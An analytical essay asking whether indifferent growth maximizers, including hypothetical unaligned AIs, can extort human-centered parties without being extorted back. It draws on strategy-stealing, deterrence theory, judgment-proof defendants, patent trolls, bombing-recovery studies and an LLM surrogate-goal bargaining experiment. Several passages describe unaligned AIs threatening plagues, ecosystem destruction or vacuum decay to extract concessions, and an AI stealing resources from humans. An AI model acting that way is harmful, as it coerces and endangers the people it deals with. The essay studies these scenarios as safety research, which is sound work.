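# Whether indifferent growth maximizers really have little to lose in coercive bargaining

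## The claim that growth maximizers are hard to threaten

Coercive bargaining is negotiation in which at least one side threatens to harm the other unless it gets what it asks for. Economists and strategists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly with states, firms and criminals in mind. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked how it would go between parties with very different aims. One party is a growth maximizer, an agent that wants only more resources, a larger share of them, or faster use of them. It is indifferent to what others value, giving it no weight for good or ill. The other is a human-centered party, meaning a person, group or state, with any AI acting for it, that cares about particular people, places and ways of life. A recurring worry in this writing is that the growth maximizer has the advantage, because it can threaten irreplaceable things and has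 none itself.

### A bargain over a valley

Suppose an automated mining company, whose only aim is to own as much capital as possible, has a dam above a river valley. The people of the valley own a lithium deposit that is worth $10 million to the company. They would rather leave the ground alone, but would sell for more than $6 million. If neither side threatens the other, the price will be between $6 million and $10 million, or $8 million if they split the difference.

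Now the company announces that it will open the dam and drown the old town, after giving everyone time to leave, unless the valley offers better terms. This is a threat, a conditional commitment to make the other side worse off unless it concedes something. The terms the company asks for are its demand. Opening the dam would cost the company 2 in lost water and repairs. The valley would lose 30, measured by what the inhabitants would give up to prevent it. The threat's harm-to-cost ratio (the target's loss divided by the threatener's cost) is therefore 15.

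The threat changes the disagreement point, which is what each side ends up with if they strike no bargain and the threats go ahead. Before, a failure to agree left everyone as they were. Now it leaves the company down 2 and the valley down 30. The inhabitants would hand over the deposit for nothing and pay up to 24 on top to keep their town, while the company would pay as much as 12 for the deposit if it had to. Splitting the difference now gives a price of minus 6: the valley parts with its lithium and $6 million besides. Leverage is how far a side's power to harm the other moves the bargain in its favor, and here it comes to 14, although the town still stands. (All this supposes that the inhabitants believe the company. Once they have refused, opening the dam earns it nothing and costs it 2.)

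The inhabitants will look for a counter-threat, a way to impose losses on the company in return. Suppose they can wreck its turbines, worth 5. The company has no attachment to the turbines and will buy new ones. Most of the disagreement about growth maximizers is over whether a loss like this is serious or a nuisance. The company wants capital and the turbines are capital, so losing them undoes half of what the deposit is worth to it. But a very large company may earn the 5 back in a week.

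### Copying the other side's strategy

The worry about threats grew out of a more hopeful idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. For example, an AI working for humans could copy the unaligned AI's business plan and earn money for them. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and the unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica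 Taylor. He did not think the assumption was strictly true, but he thought it was a good default from which to look for exceptions, and he listed eleven.

Two of the exceptions concern threats, and *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reader's reply to Christiano, shows how they arise. Taylor's symmetry argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, so no player can reduce the total value. In the real world, players can destroy value, and threatening to do so becomes a bargaining tool with unpredictable results.

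Christiano calls one of the two exceptions "human fragility". An AI that acts for humans may have to keep them alive, both because they want to live and because they need time to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need to keep humans alive, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. Putting some people into cold storage, to be revived later, would reduce this vulnerability. Christiano thinks that this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy in a world where it was necessary.

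He adds in a parenthesis that the asymmetry may also run the other way. Values that reside in machines depend on a great deal of complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or lesser liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems. He doesn't develop the point or quantify either liability. But it makes it harder to rest the general claim on his example, because a paperclip maker with power plants and chip factories has something an enemy could break.

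His other exception is "value-sensitive bargaining". Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents can't do the same. Christiano leaves out the arithmetic. If the Y-agents value resources in proportion to their amount, they stake 1% of the world to win 50%, so the threat is worth making if they think there is more than a 2% chance that the X-agents will give in. The X-agents would have to stake 99% to make the same threat, and they already have more than half. Christiano has no strong view on how severe the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal.

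The example's relevance to growth maximizers is less clear. The Y-agents have leverage over the others because they own so little. Christiano does not specify what Y is, and the calculation does not depend on it.

Indifference matters more in *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a good future through trade. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude more broadly that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to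 extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

They acknowledge that they have not looked into the subject in depth, and the example is incomplete. Alice loses nothing by mistreating animals because she is indifferent to them, but how hard she is to threaten depends on what she does care about. If she has a fortune and wants a bigger one, Bob can threaten the fortune.

### Locust-like values

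The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the purest growth maximizer in this literature in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025. He imagines "locust-like" value systems, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasts them with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with an alien goal. The paperclip maximizer gathers resources to make something with them, so it and a utilitarian can follow the same plan until the last step, and both would be glad to avoid a wasteful race. They have nothing to agree on with locusts, which want the waste. Carlsmith imagines that burning a whole galaxy would get its owner to the next one slightly faster, perhaps by 1%. Locusts would burn it, but anyone with a use for the galaxy, including a paperclip maximizer, would think this crazy.

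Carlsmith's main fear about locusts is that they would outrun everyone else, and he does not argue that they would be hard to threaten. The point about threats is closer to "unique vulnerabilities", a separate item in his list of ways that strategy-stealing might fail. There he says, in a sentence or two, that good values may specifically need to protect "the frail biological humans". The claim that growth maximizers can extort others without being extorted back requires combining the two points, so that a rival with no attachments faces a side with humans to look after.

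A questioner at the talk pointed out that either side could have such failures. Destroying resources, for instance, might go against the bad agent's values too. Carlsmith largely agreed, and admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy" of him to choose, from all possible value systems, the rival against which goodness does worst. Another rival might have weak and vulnerable humans of its own to protect. On his account, then, the vulnerability depends on which two value systems are in conflict, and how often that particular pairing would arise is a separate question.

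In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter guessed that there is about an 80% chance that space favors defense, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. That would make a growth maximizer's distant holdings hard to attack, but it would protect everyone else's too. The commenter also guessed that there is around a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause something like vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy whatever it reached. If that is possible, a group with 1% of the world's resources might be able to make the threat in Christiano's example.

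### Three kinds of growth maximizer

"Wanting only to grow" covers several different aims, and they come apart as soon as someone starts breaking things.

A stock maximizer wants the largest possible stock of resources at some distant date T. If R(t) is what it holds at time t, it cares only about R(T). The mining company is a stock maximizer. A paperclip maximizer behaves like one for most of its existence, because having more resources at the end lets it make more paperclips.

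A share maximizer cares about its holdings relative to its rivals', so its score is R(T) divided by the total everyone holds at T. Examples would be a state that judged itself only by its power relative to its neighbors', or a firm that cared about market share but not market size.

A speed maximizer wants to use up resources as fast as it can. Unused resources matter to it only if they help it consume faster. Carlsmith's locusts are an example.

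Suppose a war destroys half of what everybody owns. The stock maximizer loses half its capital, which matters less to it the more it can rebuild by T. The share maximizer has the same share as before. The speed maximizer has less left to consume, but it may not regard the war as a loss if it counts burning things in a war as consumption. Their relative losses would be different under a delay, which destroys nothing. A general claim about what "growth maximizers" have to lose is therefore likely to be true of one of them but not another.

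### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the claim is this:

1. A threat works only if it endangers something that the target values.
2. A growth maximizer values nothing fragile: no particular person, place or way of life.
3. So an opponent can put little of what it values at risk.
4. So when a growth maximizer bargains with a human-centered party, leverage runs one way.

Step 1 is nearly uncontroversial. Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the opening chapter of his book on military coercion, wrote that exploiting a power to hurt requires knowing "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". But the step is true only if what an agent values includes its means as well as its ends. A threat to the company's turbines affects it even though it values them only for the money they earn.

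Step 2 depends on what "fragile" means. The old town in the valley is both easy to destroy and impossible to replace. A growth maximizer by definition cares about nothing irreplaceable of that sort, but much of what it owns may still be easy to destroy, as Christiano's parenthesis about infrastructure suggests. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if the growth maximizer can replace whatever an enemy can break, quickly and with few resources. That depends on engineering and growth rates, and it does not follow from the agent's values.

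Step 3 is the most doubtful. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can accept the theft, or they can retake the zinc and punish the AI at some loss to themselves. Possible punishments include fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond that the AI posted for good behavior. The AI prefers successful theft to trade, and trade to theft followed by punishment. If the humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it, they will punish; the AI can foresee this, so it trades. The threat doesn't require the AI to care about any person or place, because a punishment such as a cap on electricity would mean fewer paperclips.

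This proves only that such deterrence is possible, since Thompson assumes that the punishment is harsh enough to deter. The other side disputes whether humans could inflict a punishment that harsh. Thompson later considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish. Even then, he argues, humans can withhold future production, because nobody can steal goods that do not yet exist. By threatening to produce only enough to live on, they make theft unprofitable, and a patient AI does better to pay in advance. This threat targets future growth rather than existing capital, so its force depends on how bad delay and lost expansion would be for the AI.

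Someone might object that declining to produce is a refusal to trade, not a threat. Tobias Baumann, who writes on the prevention of large-scale suffering, notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. If he is right, whether we call the refusal a threat matters less than how much worse off it would leave the AI.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. An opponent that can put only a little of the growth maximizer's wealth at risk has little leverage, but that may be enough to defeat a small demand. Baumann's conditions for extortion to work well are all comparative. For example, the threatener should stand to gain much more than it can lose, and the threat should hurt the target much more than the threatener. In the valley, the comparison is between turbines worth 5 and a deposit worth 10. The company's total wealth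 matters only if it changes how much the company minds losing the 5. Schelling likewise held, in a passage that the Stimson Center quotes, that the willingness to hurt and the credibility of a threat depend on how much the adversary can hurt in return.

In the same passage, Schelling also makes a point on the other side, that opposing strengths may cancel each other but "pain and grief do not". If the company opens the dam and the inhabitants wreck the turbines, the town is still under water. A counter-threat can get the valley better terms or deter the company from making its threat, but carrying out the counter-threat restores nothing the inhabitants cared about.

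## Different ways of having little to lose

Wrecking the mining company's turbines would cost it 5. Whether 5 is little or much depends on what we mean by having "little to lose", and the phrase can mean at least five things:

- The company owns almost nothing, so there is hardly anything to wreck.
- It owns turbines but doesn't care about them.
- It cares about them but can easily replace them.
- Even the worst outcome, losing everything, would not be very bad by its own lights.
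- Its property is so well hidden, defended or far away that attacking it costs more than the attack is worth.

A growth maximizer fits some of these descriptions better than others. It owns almost nothing only if it has failed or just started. It cares only about its total holdings, not which turbines it has, so the second description applies to each item but not to the total. How easily it can replace a loss depends on how fast it grows and what else the attack destroyed. How hard it is to reach depends on engineering and distance, and anyone can use the same defenses. The claim that its worst outcome isn't very bad has the most truth in it.

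### Defendants who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects the defendant's behavior. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he treats the risk of that accident the same as the risk of a $30,000 one.

In Shavell's model, an injurer with assets y chooses a level of care x. The care costs him x and lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does damage L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. The injurer cannot pay more than y, so if he is risk-neutral he minimizes x + p(x)y. The poorer he is, the less care he takes, and below some level of wealth he takes none.

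Suppose a precaution costs 3 and cuts the chance of an accident that does damage of 100 from 20% to 10%. The precaution prevents expected damage of 10, so it is worth taking. But an injurer with assets of 20 can lose at most 20, so the precaution saves him only 2 in expectation and he doesn't take it.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which frees an injurer from all liability if he has taken proper care. The same man now faces an expected penalty of 4 (20% of 20) if he is careless and nothing if he is careful, so he pays the 3 for care. Threatening someone who has little can therefore still work if complying completely removes the risk of the penalty.

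Most of Shavell's remedies give the injurer something else to lose. The law can make him buy insurance, extend liability to his employer or parent company, or threaten him with prison, which frightens even people who have no money. It can also bar people from a dangerous activity unless they own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell later noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such rules may improve decisions about risk but may also exclude some people with few assets who should be allowed to take part.

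A growth maximizer is close to the reverse of a judgment-proof defendant. Prison would only delay it, but it has assets to lose, and it has more of them when it is doing well. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that keeping all agents "vulnerable" enough to deter them from making threats could be a promising way to prevent extortion. A growth maximizer with visible assets is vulnerable in this way without anyone having to arrange it.

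A growth maximizer could still become judgment-proof if it can do more harm than it could ever pay for. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A growth maximizer that could release a plague would be in the same position, however rich it was. But victims can deter extortion by taking more from the threatener than it expects to gain, even if that is less than their full loss. In the valley, the threat to open the dam improved the company's price by 14. A guaranteed penalty of 15 for making the threat would have made it unprofitable, even though the inhabitants would have lost 30 in the flood.

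The company could also transfer the dam to a subsidiary that owns nothing else, so that the inhabitants could sue only that subsidiary. Courts sometimes make a subsidiary's shareholders pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Saboteurs can ignore the legal separation and attack the parent company's other property.

### Patent companies without products

A judgment-proof defendant differs from a growth maximizer in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Patent disputes are a cleaner comparison because everyone involved wants money.

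A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. *From Arms Race to Marketplace* (Chien 2010) describes how technology companies stockpiled patents so they could retaliate against any competitor that sued them. The networking equipment maker Cisco filed one patent in its first ten years, six in 1994, and more than 750 a year by 2002. Two manufacturers with large portfolios can each endanger the other's product revenue, so both have a reason to stay out of court.

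Patent-assertion entities, which critics call patent trolls, make no products and use patents mainly to collect license fees. Because they have no products that could infringe a patent, they can't be countersued for infringement, and so have, in Chien's words, "little to lose from patent litigation besides legal fees". One of them, NTP, sued Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, over five patents and won a settlement of $612 million. Research In Motion could not have deterred the suit by collecting patents of its own.

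Such companies are safe from one particular threat, a patent countersuit, because they make no products that could infringe. They aren't necessarily poor, and they are no more indifferent than the manufacturers they sue. Acacia, one of the largest, had taken in $410 million by the time Chien wrote. Chien distinguishes a patent's intrinsic value from its "exclusion value", the amount an owner can extract by asserting it. The exclusion value is much higher once the patent passes from a manufacturer to a company that nobody can countersue.

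The evidence that mutual exposure deters manufacturers from suing each other is less clear. Chien examined 575 suits between large companies over hardware and software, filed between 2000 and 2008. Both sides were in the same primary line of business in fewer than a third of these suits, and their businesses did not overlap at all in nearly a third. Suits between large companies in the same line made up less than 9% of all the high-tech suits studied. Chien calls the result a partial truce. It is what we would expect if stockpiles deterred direct competitors, but nobody knows how many suits there would have been without them.

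Manufacturers also sue in areas where they have no business of their own at risk. General Electric's licensing arm sued the computer maker Lenovo over modem and video-compression technology, which is outside General Electric's core business. Lemley and Melamed (2013), in *Missing the Forest for the Trolls*, found that trolls had come to make most patent assertions, but that assertions by companies that use their patents can cause problems at least as costly. Firms with a lot to lose still make threats, though their exposure affects whom they can safely threaten.

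A growth maximizer is more like Cisco than like NTP. To grow, it needs mines, factories, power and usually trading partners, and an opponent can attack or cut off any of them. It could sell all this and live on license fees, but then its growth would depend on other people continuing to produce things and pay. It would be more practical to copy General Electric and choose disputes where it has little to protect. If the mining company had a dam above the valley but no turbines there, the inhabitants would have to travel to damage anything it valued.

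### Aims that can be put at risk

Terrorist groups look harder to deter than defendants or patent companies. Some of their members will die for the cause, and many groups have no "return address" at which an enemy could retaliate. The Bush administration's 2002 security strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, argue that it can work, because a group that doesn't fear for its members' lives or property may still fear damage to its cause.

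They define deterrence as a threat combined with an offer. The target must expect to do worse if it acts and better if it refrains, so there must be an outcome that both sides prefer to the one in which each harms the other as much as it can. Such an outcome exists when the deterring state can accept part of what the group wants. The state can then grant that part and threaten to take it away. Strong motivation strengthens this threat, since a group that cares intensely about a political goal will be reluctant to accept even a small risk to it.

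Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), an insurgent group then fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and US governments accommodated some of its political goals on the condition that it stay away from al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant network. Trager and Zagorcheva think this approach could even induce the MILF to supply intelligence on al-Qaida's local operatives. They contrast it with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, another group in the region. Philippine troops with American help found and killed many Abu Sayyaf members, but using force against several groups at once gives those groups a shared reason to work together.

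The governments wanted the MILF only to avoid certain partners, which is much less than giving up its own fight, and the case doesn't show that a larger demand would have succeeded. Trager and Zagorcheva also accept that some groups, including parts of al-Qaida, want the opposite of what the deterring state wants. No threat will stop such a group, though a threat may lead it to wait and prepare a bigger attack. Even a successful bargain may not last. Trager and Zagorcheva describe a 1996 agreement under which Hezbollah stopped attacking targets inside Israel as generally successful up to the time of writing, but Hezbollah and Israel were at war by the summer of 2006.

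A growth maximizer is as single-minded as the most committed of these groups, and its opponents don't need to study its ideology to know what it wants. It is also indifferent rather than opposed to what they value. The mining company and the inhabitants would each rather keep both the town and the turbines than lose both, so they have room for the kind of bargain that Trager and Zagorcheva describe. Two share maximizers facing each other alone would have no such room, because any share that one gained the other would lose. But a share maximizer facing people who care about a town still has something to offer them and something to fear from them.

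The lack of a return address, meaning a known target for retaliation, is a more serious difficulty. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that states can find members of terrorist groups if they spend enough on the search, and can set back a group's aims without finding anyone, by helping its opponents or restricting its fund-raising. Hiding would probably be harder for a growth maximizer than for a terrorist cell, because large-scale industry is hard to conceal. But it might be able to spread its property out, armor it or move it far away. Carrying out a counter-threat would then do less harm for the resources used, and in the extreme case the growth maximizer would have a great deal to lose but nobody would be able to take it.

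### The floor at zero

So far, the growth maximizer looks about as exposed as any other owner of capital. But the worst an enemy can do to an agent that wants only resources is take everything it has. Someone who cares about suffering regards some outcomes as far worse than nothing, and a threatener can create those outcomes with its own resources, however little the victim owns.

Suppose that a growth maximizer has 100 units of resources and values them in proportion to their amount. An enemy threatens it with total ruin, and there is a 1% chance that the enemy would follow through. The growth maximizer would give up at most 1 unit to remove the risk. Now suppose that a human-centered party also has 100 units but faces a 1% chance of an atrocity that it values at minus 9,900. If it refuses the demand, it has a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of minus 9,900, which average out at zero, so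 it would do just as well to hand over everything it has.

More generally, let q be the chance that the enemy carries out the threat. A growth maximizer with holdings W will concede up to qW. A party that cares about suffering, with holdings V and facing an outcome worth −S, will concede up to q(V + S), or all of V if that is less. Extortion could therefore ruin either side, but the growth maximizer gives up everything only if the enemy is certain to act, while the party that cares about suffering can give up everything even when the threat is probably a bluff.

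The floor protects a poor growth maximizer much better than a rich one. Even with the floor, a rich one that has 100 and demands 5 can lose twenty times what it stands to gain.

The asymmetry also doesn't divide growth maximizers neatly from human-centered parties. The inhabitants of the valley value their town at 30, so there is also a limit to what they can lose if the company floods it. The people without such a limit are those who care about something that can keep getting worse, such as the amount of suffering in the world.

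In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how much executed threats could damage the future if they used up a small but meaningful fraction of all resources. The answer depends heavily on which moral view is correct. On some views, goods and bads are counted separately, and there is an upper limit on how much value goods can add. A large civilization would probably reach that limit, and then nothing it did could make up for further suffering. If bads have no limit, or a much more distant one, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the future to be worse than nothing. If instead goods and bads offset each other within a single total that has an upper limit, and bads don't weigh much more heavily, they think a very good future is still likely.

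They doubt that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. The floor at zero may be one reason. A ban on threats would protect a growth maximizer from losing its capital, but it would protect others from things they consider much worse than losing theirs. The growth maximizer therefore has less reason than others to agree to the ban, and more reason to ask for payment if it does.

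Their point that people with good values may be less willing to make threats could widen the gap, since the side that is easier to hurt would also be less willing to retaliate. Against a growth maximizer, though, this reluctance may not apply. Bob might refuse on principle to mistreat animals or people, but he could wreck an extortionist's turbines without injuring anyone, unless the turbines also supply a hospital. Fisher (2007) raised a similar objection to deterring terrorists in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*. He thought deterrence might be possible in theory but would require policies that conflict with core American values.

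### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

A party with no limit on how much it can lose might try to create one. For example, Baumann proposed in 2017 that people give an AI agent acting for them an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the people really care about.

Suppose that the valley's negotiating agent minds the company burning 2 of the company's own money as much as it minds the company flooding the town. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost the company as much as opening the dam, and the company wins the same concessions because the agent treats the two threats alike. The price of the deposit is still minus 6. But if the talks fail and the company carries out its threat, the company loses 2 and the town is not flooded.

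The inhabitants are therefore as open to extortion as before, and have protected themselves only against the threat being carried out. For this to work, the company must believe that the agent cares about burned money, and must be willing to switch threats. If the agent treats both threats alike, the company has no reason to prefer either, so the inhabitants might make their agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. An indifferent growth maximizer should respond to even a small difference, because it gains nothing from the flood itself. A company that hated the valley, or expected to profit from its ruin, might open the dam anyway.

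Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

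The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the money-burning threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They first had to write instructions to correct two problems. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

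They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses (69 scenarios for training, 32 for testing).
- A three-step procedure asked the model, in separate conversations, to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation.
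- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior most closely, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which Oesterheld and colleagues measured in 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a fire in a house full of cash. It changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9, and the simple prompt by a little over 5, or more than 10 if the model couldn't reason before answering. But under the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5, the weakest model, refused to translate so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

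The experiment did not test growth maximizers. The models acted for ordinary people and businesses like David's, and each threat was a fixed piece of text. No threatener had to choose between burning money and spreading rumors, so we can't tell from the results whether a real threatener would accept the substitute. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) were also several generations old by the end of 2026.

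An agent can adopt a surrogate goal even if it doesn't care about suffering. A growth maximizer whose turbines were under threat would have reason to adopt one, because it would rather see the inhabitants burn their money than lose the turbines.

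## What a growth maximizer loses when its capital is destroyed

The mining company would rather keep its turbines, but it can build new ones if it loses them. How long that takes depends on how much an enemy destroys and how fast the rest grows.

### Setback time

Suppose an agent's holdings grow at a continuous rate g, so that holdings of R become Re^(gt) after t years. An enemy destroys a fraction f of them and leaves (1 − f)R. The agent is back at its old size after s years, where (1 − f)Re^(gs) = R. Solving for s gives the setback time:

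s = ln(1/(1 − f)) / g

At g = 0.30, which amounts to 35% growth a year, losing half costs 0.693/0.30 = 2.3 years and losing 90% costs 7.7 years. A slow economy and a very fast one give quite different answers:

| Fraction lost | g = 0.03 | g = 0.30 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 years | 2 months | 6 days |
| 50% | 23 years | 2.3 years | 12 weeks |
| 90% | 77 years | 7.7 years | 9 months |
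| 99% | 154 years | 15.4 years | 18 months |

The setback time grows without limit as f approaches 1, and an agent that loses all its capital can't recover because it has nothing to regrow from. In practice, an agent can probably lose the ability to recover before all its capital is gone. For example, a mining company might still have 1% of its capital but be unable to mine because it has one excavator and no fuel.

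### Back to the old size but still behind

A fast grower is more vulnerable than the right-hand column of the table suggests, because it can regain its old size and still be behind where it would have been. After 2.3 years the damaged company has the capital it started with, but without the attack it would have had twice as much. It never makes up those 2.3 years. A company that starts with 100 and grows at 0.30 for 20 years ends with about 40,300, or about 20,200 if it loses half its capital on the first day. A stock maximizer therefore loses half of what it would have owned at its deadline T, however fast it grows.

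Losing turbines worth 5 matters even to a company that can earn 5 in a week, because the same company can earn the deposit's 10 in two weeks. By T, growth will have multiplied the lost 5 and the gained 10 by the same factor, so destroying the turbines still cancels half of the deposit's value. This is true for a company of any size, as long as it values resources in proportion to their amount.

Rebuilding helps a stock maximizer only if damage makes it grow faster than it otherwise would have, or if its growth eventually runs into a ceiling. Suppose the supply of ore limits the company to 1,000 units of capital, and its growth slows as it approaches that limit (a logistic curve). It starts with 10 units and loses half. Compared with what it would have had without the loss, it has 46% less after 10 years, 17% less after 20, and under 0.1% less after 40. A stock maximizer with a firm ceiling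 and a distant deadline therefore loses little from bombing, provided nobody else takes the ore while it rebuilds.

A share maximizer can't count on regrowth to make up its loss. If two equal rivals grow at the same rate and one loses half its capital, the split goes from 50/50 to 33/67 and stays there. By the time the damaged rival regains its old size, the other has doubled. To get back to 50/50, the damaged rival would have to grow faster, and even with an advantage of 5 percentage points a year it would need 14 years. A dominant share maximizer is better protected, since one that owns 90% of all capital and loses half of its holdings still has 82% of what remains.

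A speed maximizer may not mind if an enemy sets fire to its coal heap. But if the enemy blows up half its furnaces, the maximizer's rate of burning halves, and at g = 0.30 that rate takes 2.3 years to recover.

### Bombed cities and districts

These figures assume that whatever survives keeps growing at the old rate. Economists have tested a similar assumption on places bombed in wartime and found that those places did better than the formula predicts.

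American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed almost half the buildings in them. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether the cities stayed smaller as a result. Their sample of about 300 cities included many that had not been bombed. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per inhabitant to estimate how much the bombing had reduced each city's population growth between 1940 and 1947. They then estimated a coefficient relating this wartime shock to growth after 1947, which would be 0 if the shock had no effect on later growth and the damage was permanent, or −1 if the cities later regained all the growth they had lost.

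The estimate was close to −1. The typical city regained its relative size within about 15 years after the war, and even Hiroshima was back on its prewar trend by about 1975. Relative size is a kind of share, so these cities regained lost share, which the damaged rival in the example could not do. A city that had lost half its people would have had to grow 4.6 percentage points a year faster than the others to recover in 15 years.

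Population is an imperfect proxy for capital, since people who fled can return. But in a follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) found that bombed cities typically also regained their share of manufacturing, and even the particular industries they had before.

Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, used American military records to compare 584 districts. A tenth of the districts received nearly 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets. Bombers may have chosen districts that were already unusual, so Miguel and Roland also used a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South, to predict how heavily it was bombed. They found no robust effect on poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density about 25 years after the war.

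Both studies compare places within one country, so neither can measure the war's effect on the country as a whole. If the war made every Vietnamese district poorer, a comparison between districts would not show it. The same problem arises with a growth maximizer that has many sites. The company can quickly replace the valley's turbines with money from its other mines, and the valley site will then show a full recovery, but the company as a whole will still be 5 poorer.

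The bombed places also had advantages that a growth maximizer might lack, because most of their people survived, along with what they knew. In the standard model of economic growth, a place that loses half its capital but none of its workers loses only about a fifth of its output (if capital's share of income is one third). Each remaining machine then produces nearly 60% more, so new investment earns unusually high returns and growth speeds up. An automated company's workers are robots and computers, so an attack that destroys half of them and half of the factories halves output without raising the return on new investment. If the attack hits only power lines, and the computers and designs survive, the company's recovery should be more like Japan's.

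Outsiders also helped. Japan received American aid, and Miguel and Roland found that the more heavily bombed Vietnamese provinces got more state investment in the decade after the war. A growth maximizer that has just tried to flood a town can expect less help, though it could probably still borrow if lenders thought it would repay.

The bombing had also stopped in both countries. An enemy that can strike once may be able to strike again after the agent rebuilds its turbines. If the enemy destroys a fraction f of the agent's capital every τ years, the agent's average growth rate falls from g to g − ln(1/(1 − f))/τ. At g = 0.30, losing half every 2.3 years brings average growth to zero.

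### Which capital is exposed

An attacker can do more damage with the same effort by hitting a small part that everything else depends on. The Allies tried this in 1943 with raids on Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that attacks on the bearing industry had measurably affected essential war production. The Germans had drawn on stocks, moved production elsewhere and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. Attacks on oil plants worked much better. By the Survey's figures, aviation gasoline output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The loss from destroying a plant therefore depends less on the plant's value than on whether the owner can find a substitute before stocks run out.

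Capital is most exposed if it is fixed in place, concentrated and slow to build. Dams, power stations and chip factories have all three properties. Software and technical knowledge have none of them if the owner keeps copies in enough places, because an attacker has to find every copy. But software needs a computer to run on, so an agent that had lost all its hardware and kept its software could start again only if someone sold, lent or gave it more, or if it could steal some.

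Fixed capital can weaken its owner's bargaining position even before anyone attacks it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign mining or oil company has a strong position before it invests, because the host government wants the project and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has invested, it can't take the mine away, and the government can demand higher taxes or a share of ownership. In 1971, Chile nationalized the large copper mines that American companies had developed there.

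The inhabitants of the valley might have done well to wait until the dam was finished before negotiating. A growth maximizer can foresee this and insist on guarantees, or build where it expects to keep control, but it has to sink capital somewhere to grow. Vernon's argument depends on the owner needing the particular site. If the company has a thousand similar dams, a threat to one puts only that dam's value at risk. A government that seizes a mine is also in a different position from a saboteur, because it gets a working mine.

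### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

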